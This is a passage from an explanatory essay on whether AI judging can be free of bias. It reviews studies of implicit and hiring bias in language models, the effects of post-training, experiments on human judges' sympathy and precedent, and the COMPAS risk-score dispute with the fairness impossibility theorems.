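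Researchers first measured these links in word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. *Bias in AI systems*, another review, describes a test of whether, for example, male names lie closer than female names to words about careers. But a link inside the model may not appear in its answers. Developers use post-training partly to stop models from expressing prejudice, though it can also introduce bias if the people or models grading the answers rate biased ones higher.

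### Models that pass the explicit tests

The best-known evidence that stereotypes survive post-training comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something wrong, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

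They then borrowed a method from psychology. People who sincerely reject racism are often still quicker to pair black faces or names with unpleasant words, and the Implicit Association Test measures that difference in speed. A language model's speed means nothing here, so Bai and colleagues gave each model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. If half the words concern weddings and half concern offices, the score is

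(share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

A model that assigns Julia five of seven wedding words and two of seven office words, and assigns the rest to Ben, scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means no stereotyping, and 1 means the model assigned every word according to the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 had to choose between "white" and "black" for each word, and it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

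The study tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed 19 of them. The strongest associations included links between "black" and words for guilt or weapons, which would be alarming in a criminal court. Larger models tended to show stronger associations than smaller ones.

Because an association does harm only when it changes a decision, a second test measured the model's decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the black candidate for a secretarial one, and to choose Ben to lead a management workshop and Julia to lead one on weddings. These decisions were less stereotyped than the word lists, but they still disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than expected by chance.

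Much of the bias disappeared when GPT-4 was asked about one person at a time and answered yes or no. That format is an awkward fit for adjudication, because a court often has to choose between two people, such as a landlord and a tenant who disagree about a carpet stain.

The study is limited as evidence about judging. Bai and colleagues built the decisions to mirror the word lists, and acknowledge that this makes the decisions less realistic. Choosing who leads a workshop on weddings doesn't affect anyone's legal rights. The model also had no evidence about the two invented people, so it had little besides stereotypes to base its choice on, whereas a case file would give it much more information.

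Some newer models also score lower for bias when they reason before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first. But reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and a lower score on word lists doesn't guarantee fairer decisions.

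### Anonymised résumés

A court worried about these results might delete every name from the file. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in hiring. They took 100 job descriptions from Singapore and had a model write one nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of every résumé by adding a few lines about languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, while the qualifications stayed the same. One version listed Mandarin and a robotics club, and another listed Tamil and classical Indian dance.

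The 18 models in the study scored at least 0.92 for identifying candidates' ethnicity and 0.91 for gender, on a scale where 1 means perfect identification. Candidates' languages were almost enough on their own to identify ethnicity. No single line revealed gender as clearly, but several weaker clues together did. One model's score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

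The added lines also affected which groups did well. In one test, each model compared a résumé containing the lines with the same résumé without them. Across the models, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, while Indian candidates of both sexes averaged about 6.6. In the other test, the models scored every résumé separately, and Malay women came last. When Tan and colleagues asked the models to give an explanation before deciding, the gaps between groups widened slightly on average, but the effect varied so much between models that it may be chance.

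The differences were smaller than the rankings suggest, with the best and worst groups typically only six or seven percentage points apart in how often they won a comparison or reached the top score. The added details were also deliberately stereotyped, and some might matter to an employer, as a robotics club could for an engineering job. But job relevance can't explain everything. In a further test on four models, only the stated language differed and no job required any of the languages, yet the version with the Chinese-associated language won most often in all four.

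Tan and colleagues say their figures measure how vulnerable models are to obvious cues and don't estimate discrimination in real hiring. Even so, the study is good evidence that deleting names doesn't make a file anonymous. A tenant's messages to a landlord may mention a mosque, a home village or a language class, and a court can't remove all of that without removing evidence.

### One model in every case

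Critics also argue that even if a model is no more biased than a judge, its bias affects every case when a whole court system uses it, whereas a judge's bias affects only the cases that judge hears. A single model would end the lottery among asylum judges in Miami, but if it undervalued some kind of evidence that Colombians often rely on, no Colombian applicant could hope to draw a judge who weighed it differently.

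Using several models may help less than it seems. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of job applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would usually reject them. If each model had tossed a coin, this would have happened to about 1 percent of applicants. It happened to 5.6 percent with the models before post-training and to 17.3 percent afterwards.

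Most of that increase came from post-training making the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, not from bias. They agreed more about who was weaker, just as good judges would agree about a hopeless claim. The difference between age groups is worrying, though. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones, although the two versions of each profile differed only in age. An appeal to a second model would not help someone whom both models undervalue for the same reason.

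Scale also has an advantage, because investigators who find an error in a widely used model can correct it once for all future cases, whereas nobody can correct a thousand judges at once. But the model may have decided many cases before anyone finds the error.

### The appearance of objectivity

People may also trust a model's answer more than they should because it doesn't seem to come from anyone in particular. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) makes this argument about judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed this use in a case about whether the term "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Supporters hope that a model trained on billions of ordinary sentences will give a more neutral answer than a judge's intuition or a conveniently chosen dictionary.

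Pruss and Allen accept that if every judge used the same model and prompt, their rulings would become more consistent and their quirks would matter less. But they think the subjective choices would only move elsewhere. Developers choose the training data and the kinds of answer to reward, and somebody has to decide how much context to put in the prompt. In one experiment they discuss, researchers tried several prompts until a GPT model's answers about what counts as a vehicle came close to those in an existing survey. This apparent measurement depends on the researchers' decision to treat the survey's answers as correct.

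Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, worry more about the quality of the writing. They argue that a judge's opinion has authority because readers take it to record principled reasoning from the legal sources to the conclusion. Language models can produce equally persuasive opinions without that reasoning, so good legal prose is no longer a sign of good legal reasoning. They call the result "Potemkin interpretation: an attractive facade with nothing behind it".

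They also find that small changes to a prompt or a model's settings can reverse its answer to a legal question. This is in slight tension with the argument from scale, since a model whose answers change so easily doesn't repeat one error in every case. But the same model can have both problems. The wording of the file might change the outcome of individual cases unpredictably while a surname shifts the average outcome.

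These arguments are strong against the view that a model's output is neutral simply because a machine produced it, but much weaker against Klapper, who promises only a machine that people can test.

### Tests that find the opposite bias

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from tests of hiring decisions. Many recent models favour black and female applicants, whereas models that simply inherited society's prejudices should favour white and male ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear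 gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single pre-2024 model, GPT-3.5. The newer models' preference for women has much broader support. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found women 14 percent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found higher scores for women in a Japanese setting, with a significant difference in four of five models. Karvonen and Marks also found a preference for women in their hiring experiments.

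The largest of these studies, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), covered 29 models and 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13 percent more often than equally qualified men and black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but they chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often. The bias against disabled candidates ran in the historical direction but was far smaller than that of human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41 percent fewer positive responses in earlier experiments. These results may not carry over to real hiring, because the résumés stated each candidate's race, gender and disability outright. Real résumés rarely do, and such a statement may trigger whatever a model has learned about avoiding discrimination.

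Other tests still find the traditional pattern. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested several medium-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements and found that most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. The Singapore study, which used models as recent as Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, found that Chinese and Caucasian candidates did better than Malay and Indian ones.

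The results may depend partly on how openly a test signals the group. Developers watch for cues such as a name or a declared race, but not for less obvious ones such as a dance class. This doesn't explain every result, because Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi openly compared men with women and still found a preference for men. The choice of models, the country and the type of job probably matter too.

### What post-training may do

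If web text alone doesn't explain a preference for black and female applicants, post-training is the most obvious possible cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that developers who train models to avoid harming disadvantaged groups may overcorrect. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. But the study didn't compare the same models before and after post-training, which a proper test would require.

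Wang and colleagues compared ten models with their post-trained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. But the models barely responded to anything in the résumés before post-training, which also raised the weight they gave to qualifications by between 235 and 352 percent. Relative to qualifications, race and gender came to matter somewhat more and disability somewhat less. The small effects before post-training don't show that web text is free of prejudice, because a model that chooses almost at random can't show much prejudice, whatever text it was trained on.

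The researchers looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only family of models whose training data is public. In its safety data, examples that argue for a group's equality were about disability 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups their developers discuss most, though evidence from one family of models can't establish it.

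Bone and colleagues found more mixed results with ten other pairs. Post-training moved the models slightly towards black and female applicants on average, but the racial shift came almost entirely from two models that had strongly disfavoured black applicants beforehand and mostly stopped doing so. That looks more like correcting an inherited bias than overshooting. But eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, so post-training seems to have given many of them a new bias.

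Further training may also leave much of the underlying bias in place. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that covert biases in two open models changed little after training on human preferences. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared how much expertise models showed when answering prompts that mentioned different demographic groups. Training to follow instructions generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order.

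The critics' argument is strongest when it says that each stage of training can add, remove or reverse a bias, and that nobody can predict the result from history alone. The simpler version, in which a model passes on the prejudices of its training data unchanged, is wrong. Unpredictable bias still counts against the claim of bias-free decisions, because a man who loses a case because of his sex has suffered bias, whichever sex is usually favoured. But critics can't assume which side a given model will favour. Hiring tests are also an uncertain guide to courts, so tests that use court cases, such as JudiFair, are more relevant.

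Some biases have no historical counterpart. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between items of the same kind, some described by people and some by language models. On average, the models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human readers did. If the same preference appears in adjudication, a landlord who has a chatbot write the defence will have an advantage over a tenant who writes the claim without one. A test that varies only names, races and sexes will not detect this bias.

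## The case for holding judges and machines to one standard

No court makes its human judges pass a bias test before they hear cases, or asks them to prove that their written reasons were their real ones. Some scholars think that critics of AI adjudication forget this. These scholars argue that judges and machines share many faults, so both should face the same tests, and a machine shouldn't be ruled out for falling short of an ideal that judges don't meet either.

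### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators expect a kind of transparency from machines that no human decision-maker provides. For example, they cite a British House of Lords committee that said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks.

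A judge who refuses bail can cite the charge and the defendant's record, but can't describe the mental process that turned those facts into a refusal. Zerilli and colleagues think that people rely heavily on hunches and first impressions when they guess who will reoffend or repay a loan, and often invent a tidier explanation afterwards.

Zerilli and colleagues don't object to a right to an explanation, but they are concerned about what the explanation should contain. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, she might explain that she is saving for a house, which is a good explanation even though it leaves out what her neurons were doing. They want explanations of machine decisions to be at the same level, picking out the few factors that mattered and showing why they led to one result rather than another. A list of a network's weights would help hardly anyone, and a rule requiring one could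 force courts to use simpler and less accurate systems.

In 2018 this was a fairly demanding proposal, because most systems produced a score without reasons. Language models now write explanations of that kind on request. The harder question today is whether one is enough when nobody knows how it relates to the decision.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises in order to attack it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise seems doubtful even if the first is true, because judges and machines could both be too opaque. A single standard might mean demanding more transparency from judges rather than less from machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh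 go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes researchers who warn against holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to stricter standards than people. The magazine points out that someone has to show the algorithm is more accurate, which is much harder for a deposit dispute than for bail.

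Zerilli and colleagues make a similar comparison about bias. They call a bias intrinsic if it is part of how a system works, and they think human prejudice is often intrinsic because it is tied to emotions such as fear and survives contrary evidence. They think a machine's biases come mainly from bad data and are easier to correct. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because training changes a neural network's weights and so makes a bias in the data part of how the network works. Correcting the data afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the network.

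### Why people misreport their own choices

The psychological basis for the double-standard argument is a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. About 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

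Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, so they infer a plausible cause from the same everyday theories they would apply to a stranger. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same causes that the participants reported. On this account, people explain their choices correctly only when the real cause is obvious.

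If this is true of judges, a judge can write unfaithful reasons without lying. Judges are supposed to rely on statutes and precedents, so a sincere judge will think of these causes first. But choosing stockings takes a few seconds and has no consequences, while a judge may spend weeks on an opinion and may change the result after finding that the argument for it doesn't work. Finding out how much difference this makes requires an experiment on judges.

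### The war crimes appeal

In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. They modeled the case closely on that of the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić, whose conviction the tribunal overturned in 2013.

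The defendant in the experiment was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied army in Bosnia. That army shelled civilians and massacred hundreds of people. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting these crimes, which he knew about. Both sides accepted that he hadn't aimed his help specifically at the crimes, and that he must go free if the law required this "specific direction". The judges therefore only had to decide whether the law required it, and the general's character had no obvious bearing on that question.

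Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Each judge also received one of two earlier appeal decisions. The *Šainović* decision rejected the specific-direction requirement, which supported the conviction, and the *Vasiljević* decision stated the requirement, which supported an acquittal. Both precedents were weak enough that a judge could reasonably decline to follow them.

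The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) prints every judge's decision and reasons. Counting the decisions as the judges entered them gives these numbers of affirmed convictions:

| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports acquittal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 11 of 18 | 9 of 14 | 20 of 32 |

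The judges affirmed 41 percent of Horvat's convictions and 87 percent of Vuković's. The precedent had no detectable effect, and judges affirmed slightly more often when it pointed towards acquittal. Law professors whom Spamann surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

In their written reasons, by contrast, the judges discussed the statute, the precedents and sometimes the consequences for military aid. None gave the defendant's character as a ground for the decision. The closest any judge came was a dismissive reference to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", in an opinion that affirmed Horvat's conviction.

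The judges' reasons also show how easily the law can support either following a precedent or disregarding it. Lawyers call a remark in a judgment dicta if the court didn't need it to decide the case, and later courts don't have to follow it. One judge who affirmed Vuković's conviction disregarded *Vasiljević* because its remark about specific direction was dicta. Another affirmed the conviction after reading *Šainović*. That judge conceded that its remark was dicta too, but wrote that "this dicta should be transformed into decisional law".

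Both of those judges may have been sincere. Each judge saw only one version of the case, and some would have affirmed for either man, so the experiment shows that the defendant's identity changed decisions across the group, but not whose decisions it changed.

### How strong the evidence is

The sample is very small. The appendix lists 32 entries, and Spamann and Klöhn give the same number in their working paper but count 31 judges in later work. In three cases the judge's reasons support the opposite of the decision entered, apparently because the judge pressed the wrong button. Correcting these gives 9 of 17 affirmed for Horvat and 14 of 15 for Vuković, which narrows the gap to 40 percentage points. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, reports a p-value of 0.025 for the judges' sympathy effect, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect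 at least that large about one time in 40.

Three of the remaining entries contain no legal reasons, and one of those judges wrote only that there wasn't time to form a judgment. Excluding these three entries, the gap is 33 points, and a standard exact test shows that chance could produce such a gap about 8 percent of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that sympathy influenced these judges, though it measures the size of that influence poorly.

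It may also be wrong to attribute the judges' decisions to sympathy. Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality and later career as well as in remorse, and Horvat had worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. The judges might have responded to any of these differences.

Posner and Saran also suggest that remorse may be legally relevant, because a judge could arguably take it as a sign that the defendant lacked the guilty mind the crime requires. They add that no judge wrote this. The inference would also be odd here, because both sides agreed that the general knew about the crimes while he was sending help, and regret expressed years later doesn't change what he knew. Remorse can be a good reason for a lighter sentence, but the judges had to decide only whether to uphold the conviction.

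The judges also had less than an hour to deal with unfamiliar law, and several complained about it. Under that pressure they may have relied on their impression of the defendant more than they would in their own courts. But the materials didn't make the precedent impossible to use. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students based their decisions on the precedent and not on the defendant.

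Later experiments support the finding about precedent better than the one about sympathy. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law made a difference, and none that sympathy did. Whether judges favour people they like seems to depend on the case, and the earlier experiment used an extreme one, involving a general who regretted that more of his enemies hadn't died.

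### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

Defenders of judges can accept all of this and still deny that it discredits written opinions. A reason explains a decision if it helped cause it, but a reason can also justify a decision it didn't cause, by showing that the law supports the result. Suppose a judge rules for the tenant in a deposit case out of sympathy, but writes that the landlord can't prove any damage without an inventory from the start of the lease. If the law does require an inventory, the written reason justifies the ruling even though sympathy caused it.

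A justification is useful even to people who know nothing about the judge's psychology. A landlord who loses because he has no inventory learns which rule decided the case and can appeal if no such rule exists. The opinion also constrains the court's later decisions, because the next landlord without an inventory should lose too, even if the judge dislikes the tenant. On this view, the public doesn't need an accurate account of each judge's thoughts, as long as opinions state good law and judges follow them.

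This is a good reply about transparency, if that means giving reasons anyone can check against the law. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of bias. In the war crimes appeal, the law supported respectable arguments on both sides, so a judge could be swayed by the defendant's character and still write a sound opinion. A complaint of discrimination depends entirely on what caused the decision. A tenant who loses because of her surname has been wronged, even if an unbiased judge might have dismissed her claim on other grounds.

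The reply that a sound legal argument is enough, whatever caused the ruling, supports machines' opinions about as much as judges'. Someone who defends judges this way can't reject a model merely because its opinion may not record its computation. Tests of models' stated reasons are meant to check whether it does. One remaining difference is that a judge normally remembers an earlier ruling and feels some pressure to follow it, whereas a model will follow its own earlier opinion only if someone puts that opinion in the prompt or trains the model on it.

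### Appeal and responsibility

A more traditional reply is that a judge is a person whom others can question and hold responsible. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland draws on his experience as a part-time judge in the English Midlands to describe a lonely job in which judges sometimes discuss cases with colleagues, but "their decisions will be theirs and theirs alone". He also thinks good judgment depends on life experience as well as legal training.

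Questioning a judge reveals less about the decision than one might expect. During a hearing, a lawyer can notice and correct a judge's misunderstanding. Afterwards, the losing side normally can't cross-examine the judge about what really decided the case, and Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that even an honest answer might be wrong. An appeal doesn't settle the question either, because the higher court reviews the record and the stated reasons. In the war crimes opinions, it would find a legal argument in nearly every one and no mention of sympathy. Appeals can correct legal errors and some bad results, and a court could also allow them against a machine's rulings.

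Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine. A judge swears an oath, signs the ruling and can lose the job for misconduct, which a model cannot. The developer or the court that adopted the model could be held responsible for its rulings, but neither heard the landlord's case. This reply mainly concerns legitimacy, meaning whether the people bound by a decision have good reason to accept the decider's authority. A ruling could be unbiased and well explained and still lack legitimacy if no accountable person made it, and a judge can be accountable and still be biased.

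Posner and Saran suggest that an AI judge that fully matched human judges would let extra-legal factors influence its decisions while giving purely legal reasons for them. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a machine, although, on their reading of the evidence, democracies already accept human judges who do this. Zerilli and colleagues would call that a double standard. It is defensible only if something other than transparency entitles judges to more trust, such as the legitimacy they get from being appointed under the constitution or being subject to removal.

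Buckland also argues that biases may be harder to detect in AI than in human reasoning. That could be true of a secret system, but it is less likely to be true of one that outsiders can test.

### Many judges and many copies

Posner and Saran suggest that variety among judges may itself be valuable, since judges with different philosophies reach decisions in different ways. Copies of one model don't differ like this, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The difference matters most when several judges sit together. If each of three judges is wrong in 20 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

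3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10 percent of the time. Three copies of a model that all fail on the same 20 percent of cases would still be wrong 20 percent of the time. Disagreement between judges also alerts a higher court to questions that need settling, and copies that always agree give no such warning.

This reply holds only for biases that differ from judge to judge, and the sympathy effect moved judges as a group in one direction. On the corrected figures, a single judge affirmed Horvat's conviction 53 percent of the time and Vuković's 93 percent of the time. If three such judges voted independently, the majority would affirm about 54 percent of the time for Horvat and 99 percent for Vuković, which would widen the gap between the two men from 40 percentage points to 44.

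## Whether any decision rule can be free of bias

Judges and machines can face the same tests only if people agree on what counts as passing. A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, the best-known American risk score, showed how hard that is. Two sets of analysts studied defendants from the same Florida county, and one found racial bias and the other did not. They used different measures of bias, and researchers soon proved that no realistic score could satisfy both.

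### The COMPAS dispute

Most defendants booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire for COMPAS, software made by Northpointe (now Equivant). The questions cover past arrests, employment, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of a new offence within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

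The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up which defendants had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the score went wrong in very different ways for black and white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

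| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the score had rated higher risk, was 45 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had rated low risk, was 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. Both gaps hurt black defendants in a bail hearing, where a high score can mean jail.

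Northpointe replied by citing the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated higher risk who were arrested again. This was 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so the rating meant much the same for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS on the related ground that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often, a property called calibration. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of the higher-risk ratings were right for both groups, but answered that the wrong ratings were still unequally distributed between them.

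The two sides divided the same 805 people by different totals. ProPublica used the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest. Dividing instead by the 2,174 black defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk gives 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for white defendants, and the apparent bias reverses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly uses the second total to define the false positive rate. A defendant who will stay out of trouble cares about the rate based on the first total, because it is her risk of a wrong rating, while a judge deciding how far to trust a higher-risk rating needs the rate based on the second.

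### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic ties these measures together. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

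FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and that 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B reoffend:

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
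| Reoffend, with a flag | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend, without a flag | 200 | 80 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Don't reoffend, but have a flag | 75 | 30 |
| Predictive value | 300/375 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B. Flagging another 90 harmless people in group B would close the gap, but then only half the flags in that group would be right, and nobody in group A would be better off. Lowering the share of harmless people flagged in group A to 3.75 percent would also close it. But if 80 percent of group A's flags still had to be right, the score would flag only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

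In Broward County, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. If we put ProPublica's counts into the identity, this difference alone accounts for 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates, depending on which group's other figures are held fixed. Moving the cutoff doesn't remove the gap. Chouldechova found a large imbalance even when only the highest scores counted as high risk.

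The imbalance matters when a higher rating brings a harsher penalty. If the higher rating adds 12 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not be arrested again serve an average of about 2.6 months (12 × 0.214) more than white defendants who would not be arrested again.

### The theorem about scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who don't reoffend should also be the same in both groups.

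A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, note that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If reoffenders have an average score of y and everyone else has an average of x, then

py + (1 − p)x = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone who will reoffend has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the conditions can always be met by giving everyone the same score, but that score can't be used to tell people apart.

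Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can approximately meet all three only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration. It adds that if base rates differ, removing all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing useful for prediction.

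These proofs apply to predictions made by people as well as by computers. A bail judge who estimates risk from the file and the defendant's manner is subject to the same limits, so replacing the machine with a person doesn't remove them. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the exceptions, critics can always find some reasonable ground for calling a set of scores biased.

A developer who calls a system bias-free should therefore say which definition it meets and which ones it fails. Published evaluations often don't give readers enough information to judge. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that studies of risk tools mostly check predictive value, and that checking error rates, which is less common, might have led to a different assessment.

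But the theorems don't prove that race must influence decisions. A rule could estimate each person's risk correctly, jail everyone above the same level of risk, and still have unequal false positive rates across races. If bias means a systematic shift caused by a factor that shouldn't count, unequal error rates are evidence of possible bias, but aren't themselves bias.

### Are some of the definitions wrong?

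One reply is that the conflict is harmless because fairness never required most of these measures to be equal. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with an imaginary case. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could predict better.

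Suppose each person in two rooms has a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads at the marked rates, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal. A predictor that predicts heads for every coin marked above 0.5 has a false positive rate of 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, and a false negative rate of 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. The rates are higher in room B because more of its coins are hard to predict. The predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal error rates.

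The same example also counts against Northpointe's defence, because the predictive values differ between room A (75 percent) and room B (60 percent). Hedden considers 11 criteria, and the example rules out all but calibration within groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reach a similar view from statistics. They think a court should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. Forcing error rates to match can mean treating low-risk people, like the 90 harmless people in group B, as dangerous.

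Calibration is a weak safeguard, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants, so it scores everyone by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still refuses loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas.

COMPAS does worse when the groups are men and women. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Correcting this requires taking sex into account, which the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS allowed.

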